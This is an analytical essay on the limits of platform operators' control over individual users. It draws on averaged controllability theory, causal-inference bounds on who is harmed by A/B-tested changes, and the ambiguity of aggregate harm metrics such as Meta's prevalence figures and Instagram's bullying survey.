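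When A differs between members, the list of powers may have no end. For a single n×n matrix, every power from the nth upwards is a combination of the lower ones, but averaging over different matrices destroys that relation. The operator can use the extra terms by timing its inputs. Suppose the lever's effects are still 3u and −3u but now fade, with Ana keeping half of any change from one day to the next and Ben keeping a quarter. The operator pushes the lever by 13⅓ on Monday. Ana goes up by 40 minutes and Ben goes down by 40, so the average does not change. By Tuesday Ana is 20 minutes above her usual time and Ben is only 10 below his, so the average is up by five. It moves because the average of AB is not zero, even though the average of B still is.

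The operator can now bring both Ana and Ben to exactly +5. If it pushes the lever by −5 on Tuesday, Ana loses 15 minutes and Ben gains 15. This was impossible in the first example because the two people's responses did not fade at different rates, so the impossibility does not apply to averages in general.

But an operator could hardly rely on this trick. If Ben kept 49 per cent instead of a quarter, the first push would have to raise Ana's use on Monday by 1,000 of the day's 1,440 minutes. The rank conditions show only whether control is possible, and Sato points out that a network can pass such a test and still need prohibitively large inputs. Also, two users whose responses fade at the same rate always move in a fixed ratio, whatever the timing. More generally, Chen (2020) proves in *Controllability Issues of Linear Ensemble Systems over Multi-dimensional Parameterization Spaces* that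 if a linear family varies smoothly with two or more continuous parameters, no common inputs can bring all its members close to arbitrary targets. Users who differ both in how strongly they respond and in how quickly the response fades would form such a family. The theorem concerns a continuous range of members, and a real platform has a finite number of users, but among millions of users many will be nearly alike in one of these respects and different in the other.

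*From averaged to simultaneous controllability* (Lohéac and Zuazua, 2016) connects control of the average with control of every member. Averaged control leaves the differences between members free. Adding a penalty for those differences and increasing its weight without bound yields, in the limit, an input that puts every member on target, but only if the family already meets a stronger rank condition. In the first example, hitting the average already fixes u at 5, so a penalty would change nothing.

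Hernández-Santamaría, Lorenzo and Zuazua (2018) published code and a simulation of averaged control for one small family of systems. Each system has three state variables, all the systems share one input, and the target is an average of zero for each variable. The program searches for the input that minimises the squared distance between the final average and the target, plus a penalty on large inputs. The computed input brings the average to its target. Charts on the website of DeustoTech, the research centre in Bilbao that hosts the work, also plot each system separately, and their final states are generally not close to zero. This is expected, because the minimised quantity does not include each system's distance from the target.

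How far members' outcomes spread around the average depends on how much the members differ. Zuazua notes that if the dynamics change only gradually with ν, one can roughly bound this spread. If the effects on two users are 3.1u and 2.9u, an operator aiming for an average of +5 gets 5.17 for one and 4.83 for the other, a difference few people would care about. Controlling the average is thus nearly as good as controlling each member when members are alike, but users differ, which is why personalised feeds exist.

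An operator might try for something in between, such as controlling the average for teenagers as well as the average for everyone. Zuazua treats this as controlling a second, weighted average, which doubles the number of directions the input must cover. If effects are immediate and lasting, an operator can't set more averages independently than it has adjustable settings. A single threshold therefore can't set the harm rates of teenagers and adults independently, but a separate threshold for each group could. Similarly, fifteen adjustable weights could fix at most fifteen averages, which could cover the metrics on a dashboard but not the individual outcomes of a million users.

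### Which structures allow averaged control

Sometimes an engineer knows which variables affect which others but not by how much. In *Structural averaged controllability of linear ensemble systems*, Gharesifard and Chen (2021) ask which patterns of connections allow averaged control for at least one choice of the unknown strengths. These connections are between variables within each member, such as one user's habit of opening the app and that user's minutes of use, not between users.

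One of their examples has three variables and one input. The input drives the first variable, which feeds back on itself and also drives the other two. Put in terms of an app, the operator's lever strengthens a user's habit, the habit sustains itself, and it adds to both minutes and purchases. For any one user, purchases rise in a fixed ratio to minutes, so no input can set the two independently. The ratio differs between users, however. Gharesifard and Chen let a parameter σ run from 0 to 1, and give the member σ a habit that grows at rate σ, adds to minutes at rate σ² and adds to purchases at rate σ³. The averaged matrix is then

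| | Average of B | Average of AB | Average of A²B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Minutes | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Purchases | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

Its determinant is 1/240, which is nonzero, so the rank is three and an input can bring average habit, average minutes and average purchases to any three values. The operator can fully control these averages although it can't fully control any user, even one at a time. This is possible because users have different values of σ. If they all had the same σ, the averages would be as constrained as each user. The determinant is also close to zero, which suggests that some combinations of targets would take very large inputs.

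Gharesifard and Chen found conditions that were necessary and others that were sufficient, but no single test. Neshaei Moghaddam, Chen and Gharesifard (2026), in *Structural Averaged Controllability for Linear Ensemble Systems*, give a complete test for any number of inputs. Draw a dot for every variable and every input, and an arrow wherever one affects another. A pattern allows averaged control exactly when it meets two conditions:

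1. A path of arrows leads to every variable from some input.
2. Set aside every variable that lies on a loop or downstream of one. Each variable that remains must have its own pair, made up of an input and a number of steps, such that a path of that many steps leads from that input to that variable. No two variables may use the same pair.

Suppose one lever acts directly on both minutes and purchases, and there are no loops. The only pair available to either variable is "this lever, one step", so the pattern fails, and the averages of minutes and purchases always move in a fixed ratio. The pattern passes if the operator has a second lever that acts on purchases. It also passes if purchases respond to minutes as well as to the lever, because purchases can then be matched with "this lever, two steps". Finally, it passes if this week's minutes affect next week's, because minutes then lie on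 a loop and the second condition no longer applies to them.

Passing the test means averaged control is possible for some strengths of the arrows. An operator would still have to measure the actual strengths to know whether it has that control.

### How well a personalised feed fits the model

Much personalisation fits a model with a common input. X applies the same weights to every user, but their effects differ because the ranking model's predictions vary by user. In the earlier example, the model gave Ana a 0.02 probability of replying to a post and Ben a 0.002 probability. If the operator raises the weight on replies by one, the post's score rises by 0.02 for Ana and 0.002 for Ben. These numbers correspond to B(ν), which differs tenfold between two people who receive the same input.

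Scores are linear in the weights, but feeds are not, because a post either makes the top ten or doesn't. A small change in weight may do nothing to Ana's feed, and a slightly larger one may replace half of it. Over a million users, these jumps happen at different settings and mostly smooth out, so an average can respond almost linearly to a small adjustment even when no single feed does. The theory is less useful for larger adjustments. Zuazua mentions nonlinear systems only as a direction for later work.

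The model also assumes that members do not affect one another, but users do. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, what each user does depends on the recommended items and on what other users do. Even people who never meet affect one another, because the scoring model is trained on the records of many users together. In their example of an older technique, the system recommends *Forrest Gump* to Peter because three people with similar tastes liked it.

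Such links can create or destroy control over an average. The earlier lever, with effects of 3u on Ana and −3u on Ben, can't move the average. But if Ana sends Ben videos, and each extra minute she spends adds half a minute to his time, his change becomes −1.5u and the average moves by 0.75u. With effects of 3u and −u, an operator can set the average anywhere. If Ana then spends her extra time arguing with Ben, and each extra minute takes two-thirds of a minute off his time, his change becomes −3u and the operator can no longer move the average.

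Zuazua's rank condition assumes separate members, so it doesn't apply to linked users. The older test for output controllability does apply if the whole population is treated as a single large system, with the links between users in the matrix A and the averaging in the matrix C. In practice, nobody knows A, which has a trillion entries for a million users, and those entries change as the ranking model retrains on how people responded to the last setting.

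The assumption of one common input may also understate an operator's control. *Control of parameter dependent systems*, a survey chapter, distinguishes methods that give every member the same input from methods that vary the input by member. A ranking system can vary the input. If the software could set the lever separately for each user, it would use 5/3 for Ana and −5 for Ben, and both would reach +5. The operator would only have to write the rule, though it might not want to settle individual cases this way.

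However, the operator needs more than a common target to write that rule. Suppose the software raises each user's setting while that user is below +5 and lowers it when they are above. This works for Ana, whose setting climbs to 5/3 and stays there. But Ben's minutes fall whenever his setting rises. He starts below the target, so the software keeps raising his setting, and his minutes keep falling until he leaves. To avoid this, the operator needs to know at least whether Ben's own minutes rise or fall with his setting.

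## What an average effect says about any one user

Operators usually rely on A/B tests to learn how people respond to a setting. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) explains why even a perfect test can leave Ben's own response unknown.

Holland, a statistician, built on a model he credited to Donald Rubin, in which each person has two *potential outcomes*: Y_t, the result if the person gets the treatment, and Y_c, the result if not. The effect of the treatment on that person is Y_t − Y_c. Suppose Ben would spend 25 minutes on the app today with a new ranking and 30 with the old one, so the effect on him is −5 minutes. But he gets only one of the rankings today. If it is the new one, the operator records the 25 and never sees the 30. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem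 of Causal Inference."

Statisticians get around this problem by estimating the average effect over a population. The average difference between Y_t and Y_c equals the difference between their averages, so they can estimate the average of Y_t from people who got the treatment and the average of Y_c from people who didn't. Random assignment makes each group's average a fair estimate for the whole population. Holland's example of someone who needs the average effect is a state education director choosing one reading programme for all first graders. For a particular child, though, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it."

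### An average gain of two minutes

Suppose a new ranking raises average use among 100 people by 2 minutes a day. All of them may have gained 2 minutes, or 60 may have gained 10 minutes and 40 lost 10, since (600 − 400)/100 is also 2.

Sometimes the full spread of results can separate these cases. If everybody spent 30 minutes with the old ranking, the first case puts everyone at 32, while the second puts 60 people at 40 and 40 people at 20. But suppose that 40 people spend 30 minutes and 60 spend 20 with the old ranking, and that these numbers are reversed with the new one. The average rises from 24 to 26. This could happen because 20 people went from 20 minutes to 30 and nobody else changed, or because all 60 light users gained 10 minutes and all 40 heavy users lost 10. Both cases produce the same spreads, so even a test on a hundred million people couldn't tell them apart. As *Path-specific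 harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a randomised trial reveals the results under each version, but not how to match each person's result under one version with their result under the other.

### The share made worse off

When the outcome is yes or no, we can work out how much the test leaves open. Suppose 50% of users are satisfied without a change and 60% are satisfied with it. Every user is one of four types, and the test fits many mixtures of them:

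| | Fewest made worse off | The two answers are unrelated | Most made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Satisfied only with the change | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Satisfied only without the change | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Satisfied neither way | 40% | 20% | 0% |

In every column 50% are satisfied without the change and 60% with it. The people made worse off are those satisfied only without it. They are all dissatisfied once the change happens, and only 40% of users are, so their share can't exceed 40%. It can also be zero, because satisfaction rose. In general, if a share p₀ is satisfied without the change and p₁ with it, the share h made worse off satisfies

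max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026), a statistics paper on doctors' treatment choices, credits the bound to Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2000. Testing more users gives more accurate estimates of p₀ and p₁ but doesn't narrow the range between the bounds. The test does show that the change helped more users than it harmed, by a margin of 10% of all users.

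The same arithmetic applies to the courtroom formula for specific causation. In the infinite-scroll example, the probability of one in three is a lower bound. The true probability is higher if the feature also prevented depression in some teenagers.

The range is much narrower when bad outcomes are rare. In the example feed, about 9.5% of users see a rule-breaking post on a given day at the old threshold, and about 4.9% do at the new, lower one. The lower threshold might harm a user by removing a harmless post that a rule-breaking one then replaces. But this can have happened to at most about 4.9% of users, because the others saw no rule-breaking posts at that threshold.

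### What narrows the range

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies how far information about users can narrow the possible range of the "fraction negatively affected", the share of users a change makes worse off. In his opening example, half of the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half of the users from clicking and caused the other half to start. He objects to calling a change harmless merely because its average effect is zero.

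His method computes the bounds separately for each type of user that the operator can distinguish, then averages them. Suppose half of the users in the satisfaction example are regular visitors and half are occasional ones. The change lowers satisfaction among regular visitors from 80% to 60% and raises it among occasional visitors from 20% to 60%, so overall satisfaction still rises from 50% to 60%. The change made between 20% and 40% of regular visitors worse off, and between 0% and 20% of occasional visitors. Averaging these bounds, the operator knows that the change made between 10% and 30% of all users worse off.

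Kallus proves that the same data can't give a tighter range without further assumptions. He also proves that the range shrinks to a single number only if, for each type of user who gets the change, the results under one of the versions don't vary at all, which is hardly ever true of real groups of users. For example, if every regular visitor would have been satisfied without the change, then any regular visitor who is dissatisfied with it was harmed by it.

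Kallus tried the method on data from a French experiment with job counselling for unemployed people. Moving them from privately run to publicly run counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. An analysis that left out personal characteristics was consistent with this change harming nobody. Adding them raised the lower bound on the share harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. This implies that some people would find a job with private counselling but not with public counselling, though the data can't identify them.

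Assumptions can narrow the range too. If a change can't make anyone worse off, the share harmed is zero and the average gain equals the share helped. That assumption may be reasonable when engineers fix a bug that crashes the app, but it is much less reasonable for a new ranking, which shows some posts at the expense of others.

Another option is to give the same person both versions in turn, which Holland points out is how we know what a light switch does. This works only if her response to each version stays the same over time and the first version no longer affects her when she gets the second. Feeds probably break the second condition. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them finished the study.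 Moving people onto the algorithm shifted their views on several political issues in a conservative direction and led them to follow more conservative accounts. Moving people off it had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is partly because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. If so, giving Ana the algorithm in alternate weeks would still affect her in the weeks without it.

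The fundamental problem is less serious for what the software shows on a single occasion. If the operator kept the candidate posts and their scores from 8.15 on Tuesday, it could rerun the ranking with a threshold of 0.8 and check whether the video of the beating would still have reached Ana. It can't rerun her reaction to the video, and it can't reliably rerun the rest of her week, because what she did after watching affected what the model showed her next.

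### Random posts for two million people

An experiment in India shows how much an average can hide. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a video-sharing platform of about 200 million users, called TipTop in the paper. Starting in February 2023, the platform replaced the personalised ranking with randomly drawn posts for about 2 million randomly chosen users and kept it for about 6 million others. Kalra analysed the 231,814 users from both groups who used the app in Hindi and had been active beforehand, of whom 63,041 got random posts and 168,773 got the personalised ranking. A post counted as toxic if it scored above 0.2 on Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a text is to make people leave a discussion.

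Over the first month, users shown random posts viewed 27% fewer toxic posts than the control group, which viewed 19 on average. Kalra also divided users into five groups by how much of their feed was toxic before the experiment.

| | Toxic posts viewed in a month, personalised feed | Random posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 19 | about 14 | −27% |
| Least exposed fifth | 10 | 13 | +30% |
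| Most exposed fifth | 38 | about 19 | −49% |

The change roughly halved exposure to toxic posts for the users who had seen the most of them and raised it by almost a third for those who had seen the fewest. This is expected, because random posts pull every feed towards the average of the whole library. An operator that reported only the 27% average reduction would have left out that one group of users saw more abuse.

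The most exposed fifth viewed 23% fewer posts of any kind, and a follow-up survey gave weak evidence that they spent more time on other video apps, so their toxic exposure across all apps may have fallen by much less than 49%. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), a notice for a talk by Kalra, attributes the 27% fall mainly to heavy viewers using the platform less. The 2025 figures suggest that less use was only part of the cause, since the most exposed fifth's toxic views fell about twice as much as their total views.

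Holland recommends dividing a population like this to check whether a treatment has the same effect on everyone. If the average effect differs between groups, as it plainly does in Kalra's, the treatment doesn't affect everyone equally. But each fifth still contains about 46,000 people, and the rise from 10 to 13 is an average for the least exposed fifth. Some people in that fifth may well have seen fewer toxic posts.

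### Smaller groups and personalised predictions

An operator knows a great deal about Ana, so it might keep dividing its users until she is grouped only with people very like her, or train a model to predict the effect on her. This helps. In a simulation by Kallus, the possible share of users made worse off narrowed from a range of 0–50% to exactly 25% as users' characteristics better predicted their responses.

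It also leads to better decisions. In the satisfaction example, the operator could keep the old version for regular visitors and give the new one to occasional visitors. Satisfaction would then be 70%, compared with 60% if everyone got the new version. Up to 20% of users might still be getting the version that is worse for them. Kallus shows that when an operator gives each type of user the version with the better average, the operator can never prove from the data that this harms anyone, but can hardly ever rule it out.

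One obstacle is the amount of data needed. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that Republicans and independents accounted for the political effects, but warned that their sample was too small to test reliably for differences between groups. A large platform faces the same limit once it divides its users into enough groups. Suppose users' daily minutes typically differ from the average by 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-minute gain, the operator needs about 3,600 users with the change and 3,600 without it, so a million users are enough for about 140 groups. Fifteen yes-or-no characteristics produce 32,768 combinations, with an average of about 30 users in each. Models can compensate by using data from similar groups, but then the prediction for Ana depends on an assumption that people with similar records respond alike.

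The operator also has to choose the right groups to examine. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Four were meant to reduce political hostility and one to improve people's knowledge of the news. On average, the rankings cut time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and raised time on X by 0.32, so a company that looked only at total time across the platforms would see little of either change.

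The other obstacle would remain even with unlimited data. A prediction that Ana will gain three minutes is an average over everyone whose record looks like hers. Two people with identical records could respond in opposite ways, and each gets only one version at a time. An operator could instead randomise Ana's own days, with the old ranking on some and the new one on others. If the effects wore off overnight, this would measure the average effect on Ana, but not the effect on any particular day.

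However, an operator can check whether its model matches versions to users better than chance without identifying the effect on any one user. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* describes such a check for doctors. If patients do better than they would with the same number of treatments assigned at random, the doctors are using some relevant information, "knowingly or not". In the satisfaction example, giving each version to a random half of the users would satisfy 55% of them, while matching versions to types of visitor satisfies 70%. The paper also offers another way to read the bounds of 0% and 40%. A perfect adviser, who knew both of each user's potential outcomes, could add between 0 and 40 percentage points to the 60% satisfied when everyone gets the change.

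### Knowing whom one affects

Control doesn't seem to require finding out whom or what one affected. If a doctor vaccinates a thousand children against a disease that one in a hundred would otherwise catch, she prevents about ten cases. She never learns which ones, but she still made the difference to those children. If Bill throws a dart and leaves the pub before it lands, he controlled the throw as much as if he had stayed to watch.

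Control over an individual outcome does seem to require some idea beforehand of which way an action will push it. Bill knows which movement sends a dart towards the bullseye, and the doctor has good reason to think that the vaccine lowers each child's risk. An operator whose test shows satisfaction rising from 50% to 60% may not know even the direction of the effect on Ana. The operator can reasonably bet that the change will help her, since it helps more people than it harms. But if the change makes 40% of users worse off, it does the opposite of what the operator wants for those users.

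This also makes it hard to measure the operator's control over Ana's satisfaction in Shepherd's way, as the rate at which the operator's attempts cause success. If Ana is a typical user, that rate is the share of users who would be satisfied if they got the change but not otherwise, and the test results only narrow it to between 10% and 50%. If it is 10%, the change helps one user in ten and hurts nobody. If it is 50%, the change helps half of the users and hurts most of the rest, so the operator strongly influences Ana but can hardly claim to be steering her towards satisfaction.

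No person has to know which of these is true of Ana, as long as some part of the system responds to it. If software kept the old version for users whom the new one would make worse off, the operator would have a good claim to control those users' satisfaction. The gain from 55% to 70% is evidence that the model does this to some extent, but it doesn't show whether the model was right about Ana.

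## What exactly is controlled when a measured rate moves

An operator that has run a good A/B test knows it can move a rate, but it may not know what else will change, because the same movement can come about in very different ways. Philosophers of causation usually explain this with an example from medicine.

### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL causes heart disease, HDL prevents it, and the diets change the two in different proportions. Spirtes and Scheines made up these figures:

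| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor who tells a patient to bring total cholesterol to "medium" has not settled whether the patient's risk of heart disease will be 0.1 or 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines call this an *ambiguous* manipulation, because fixing the total leaves open the levels of its components. They would accept the whole range of risks, an average weighted by how likely each mixture is, or "can't tell" as a prediction of what a medium total does to the heart. A single figure would mislead. Yet a randomised trial of one diet produces a single figure, and the trial would not show that another diet leading to the same total cholesterol could have the opposite effect.

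In their second example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so at a medium level the risk is 0.3 whichever mixture produces that level. The doctor's instruction then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still no definite effect on another disease that only HDL causes. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, conclude more generally that an aggregate can be well defined among some variables and ill defined among others. They mention gross domestic product and total imports as aggregates whose components may have quite different effects.

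James Woodward turned this into a condition on causes. A variable is *realisation-independent* with respect to some effect if setting it to a given value has the same result, or the same probabilities of results, whatever lower-level arrangement makes up that value. His example in *Downward Causation and Levels* is the temperature of a gas. Vast numbers of arrangements of molecules give the same temperature, and practically all of them give the same pressure in a given container, so temperature can count as a cause of pressure. Total cholesterol, in the first example, fails the condition. Woodward relaxes it a little: it may be enough that almost all the arrangements, or the ones likely to occur, give the same result. The condition is also relative to the effect in question, so aggregates have to be judged case by case, whereas the exclusion argument would deny that any of them have effects.

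The condition concerns a metric's effects, not whether anyone can control the metric. A dieter may be able to bring her total cholesterol to any level she likes, but that doesn't give her control over her risk of heart disease.

### Ways to halve a harm rate

Operators can halve the rate of a harm. According to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021), Facebook cut the prevalence of hate speech by more than half within a year, partly through better detection technology and partly by changing what the News Feed showed.

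In the example feed, 100,000 of the 100 million daily views break the rules. Suppose that these views are spread as thinly as possible, one each to 100,000 users. Here are some ways in which the rate could fall from 0.1% to 0.05%:

| | Total views | Rule-breaking views | Users who see any | Most seen by one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| A stricter filter removes half | 100 million | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
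| People scroll twice as far, past harmless posts | 200 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| The bad items reach only a few users | 100 million | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| The operator drops the rule against half of them | 100 million | 50,000, or 100,000 by the old rule | 50,000, or 100,000 by the old rule | 1 |

When people scroll twice as far, the measured rate of harmful content can fall without anyone being spared exposure to it. Since most operators already try to increase engagement, an operator could reach its safety target this way unintentionally.

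Whether these differences matter depends on the effect in question. An advertisement shown beside a random item has the same 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing next to a rule-breaking one after the stricter filter, the extra scrolling or the concentration on a few users. For the advertiser, the rate is realisation-independent across these three changes and is probably the right number to watch.

The help desk from the earlier example, however, which gets one complaint for every fifty rule-breaking views and can answer 1,500 a day, keeps up after the stricter filter halves complaints to 1,000. If the rate falls through extra scrolling instead, 2,000 complaints still arrive and the backlog keeps growing. The staff's workload depends on the number of rule-breaking views, and the rate tracks that number only while total views stay the same. The workload also depends on how those views are spread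 across people. If the 50,000 rule-breaking views left after the stricter filter all go to 1,000 people, and nobody complains more than once, only about 640 complaints arrive.

The harm to users depends on how it accumulates with repeated exposure. If the day's first rule-breaking item does all the damage, concentrating the items on 1,000 people is far better than the stricter filter, which leaves 50,000 people harmed. If one such item does no harm but fifty do, concentration is the only change in the table that harms anyone. A rate averaged over users doesn't show this difference, much as an average effect doesn't show individual losses.

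An operator with a single lever can reply that its own manipulation isn't ambiguous, because it lowered the threshold and tested how that change affected complaints. This is a fair reply, but the test supports a claim about the threshold, not about halving prevalence in general. If managers then make "halve prevalence" next year's target and give it to a team with other levers, they can no longer use the earlier result to predict what will happen to complaints.

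Choosing a better metric helps only partly. The share of users who see at least one rule-breaking item doesn't reflect how many each person sees, and the same total count can come from many users seeing a few items or a few users seeing many. An operator could track several such metrics together, but the control theory of averages shows that one threshold can't set several of them independently, so the operator would also need more controls.

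### Instagram's two measures of bullying

In November 2021 Meta published its first prevalence figure for bullying and harassment. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) put it at 0.05–0.06% on Instagram for the third quarter, or five to six views in every 10,000. The figure covers only posts that reviewers can recognise as violations without further information, such as a report from the target. A crude greeting, for example, can be bullying or a joke between friends, depending on who the two people are.

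Instagram's researchers had surveyed users at almost the same time, between 27 June and 8 July 2021. They called the survey BEEF, after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, a list of complaints. According to their internal slides, which became public as a court exhibit (Meta, 2024), each person in a random sample got five of 22 questions and could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". The question about being a target of bullying was whether anyone on Instagram had insulted or disrespected the respondent, contacted them inappropriately, damaged their reputation, threatened them or left them out.

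| | Published prevalence | Internal survey |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Views of bullying content that needs no context to recognise | People who say someone bullied them |
| Out of | All views on Instagram | Respondents aged 13–15 whom researchers asked |
| Period | July to September 2021 | The seven days before each answer |
| Who decides what counts | Reviewers who label samples | The user |
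| Result | 0.05–0.06% | 14.4% of males, 8.6% of females |

The figures look contradictory, but they aren't. Suppose that a user sees 700 items a week, like Ana, and that bullying posts reach people at random. At a prevalence of 0.055%, about 32% of users would see at least one in a week. A rate that sounds negligible per view can therefore be a common experience per person. (Seeing bullying is also different from being its target, and the 700 is an assumption, so this calculation doesn't confirm the survey's numbers either.)

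Tomas Kabbabe, Instagram's director of data science, told a New Mexico jury in March 2026 that content banned by Meta's own rules makes up 0.35% of what teenagers see on Instagram (Dinzeo, 2026). By the same arithmetic, teenagers who see 700 items a week would see an average of about two and a half banned items. If those items were spread evenly at random, 91% of these teenagers would see at least one in any given week.

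Meta has responded that the survey and its prevalence metric measure different things. In The Hill's *Former Meta staffer’s allegations renew calls for kids online safety bill*, company spokesman Andy Stone says that prevalence counts how often people view harmful posts and that the two kinds of data do not conflict. He responded similarly in February 2026, when a court filing showed that about one in five users aged 13 to 15 had reported seeing unwanted nude or sexual images. According to Digi Bangla Tech's *Meta Survey Signals Safety Concerns for Teen Instagram Users* (2026), Stone said the figure came from a 2021 survey of users, not a review of posts.

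Stone is right about the arithmetic, but if the two measures are independent enough never to conflict, a fall in prevalence is also weak evidence that users' experiences have improved. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who worked with the Instagram well-being team from 2019 to 2021, made roughly this complaint to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he recalls that before 2015 well over 90% of the problems that users reported did not break any company policy. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to outside observers. An operator could reduce prevalence to zero without changing any of those experiences.

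Unwanted sexual advances show the gap most clearly. Respondents who had received one in the past week said it came through direct messages or chat 68.6% of the time. A private message usually has one viewer, so even if such messages were in the sample, they would barely affect a rate weighted by views. Yet each one can add a person who answers yes to the survey.

The survey also has weaknesses. In October 2021, Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past seven days, but the research team later revised the figure to 13%. Bejar's early figure of 21.8% for targets of bullying is also well above the figures for either sex in the slides. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports 270,000 responses, but only 67.5% of respondents reached the question about age.

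The survey's headline result, that 51.6% of respondents had at least one bad experience in a week, is hard to interpret. Each person answered only five of the 22 questions, so the share who had at least one of the 22 problems must be higher. But the problems included seeing too many advertisements and the app crashing, so 51.6% is not a rate of harm.

Even within the survey, the ranking of problems depends on the measure used. Seeing too many political posts came 12th by the share of people who experienced it, but 7th when the researchers multiplied that share by how often it happened to them.

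The survey also served as an A/B test, in which researchers compared ordinary users with a group from whom Instagram had withheld its community team's changes during the first half of 2021. The changes reduced the share of people who had been bothered by violent or disturbing images and the share who had trouble posting, but raised the share who worried about how Instagram used their data. The slides list no other significant differences. An operator can therefore test whether it controls what people report about their experiences, and here Instagram had some control over a few of the 22 measures.

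### A rate can move when no feed does

An operator estimates its harm rate from a sample of views. Reviewers label the sample, and the operator publishes the share they mark as violations. If the reviewers change how they label, the estimate changes even if the true rate doesn't.

This has happened repeatedly at Meta. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a measured rise in violent content on Facebook to better training of the people who label samples. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives largely the same explanation for increases in nudity and violence on both Facebook and Instagram. In the following quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) again attributes to reviewers. If so, the published rate rose by about half although users may have seen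 no more nudity than before.

The most recent figures are harder to interpret because Meta changed both enforcement and measurement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026 by closing gaps in enforcement. But in March, Meta had said it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. An outsider can't tell how much of the fall came from the change in enforcement and how much, if any, came from the change in measurement. If similar models do both jobs, they may miss the same posts, which would then be missing from both the removals and the measured rate.

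In the same period, violent content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to "real world events". In the same report, Meta takes credit for another change in its rates. Both explanations may be correct, but the rates alone aren't enough to confirm either.

The rules can also change. Meta loosened its hate speech policy in January 2025, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* quotes its later statement that prevalence "largely remained unchanged for most problem areas". Prevalence counts violations of the current rules, so a post that the new rules allow no longer counts. In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a count of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports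 that hateful comments in that count rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change. A Meta spokesman responded in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

Again, both statements could be true. Comments on politicians' posts are a tiny part of everything people view on the platforms, so they could quadruple without visibly moving the overall rate. The group presumably also counted some comments that Meta's new rules permit. The number of threats a lawmaker receives matters much more to her decision about staying in office than their share of everything people view.

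Some harms have no measured rate. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee in May that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for content that violates its Community Standards.

The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate even when everyone agrees on what to count. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of the posts and other items people produced, but about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. The first figure describes the risk to an ordinary post, and the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to appeal a removal.

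### Moving one average and missing another

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall as a result. In a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article based on leaked internal documents, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described how the company scored these interactions. A like was worth one point, a reshare without text or a reaction such as an angry face five, and a substantial comment thirty.

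Like total cholesterol, the points combine different things into one number. A thread of congratulations on a new baby and a thread of insults about immigration can score the same, so raising the score could mean more of either. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's own researchers warned that reshared posts contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation, toxicity and violence. Political parties in Europe told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. This evidence is mostly internal memos and recollections, and politics was growing angrier for other reasons too, so it doesn't establish how much the new formula contributed.

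A later change gives clearer evidence. In October 2021 Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *The Washington Post* that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' overall activity did not change, so tracking activity alone would not have shown that the weight made a difference.

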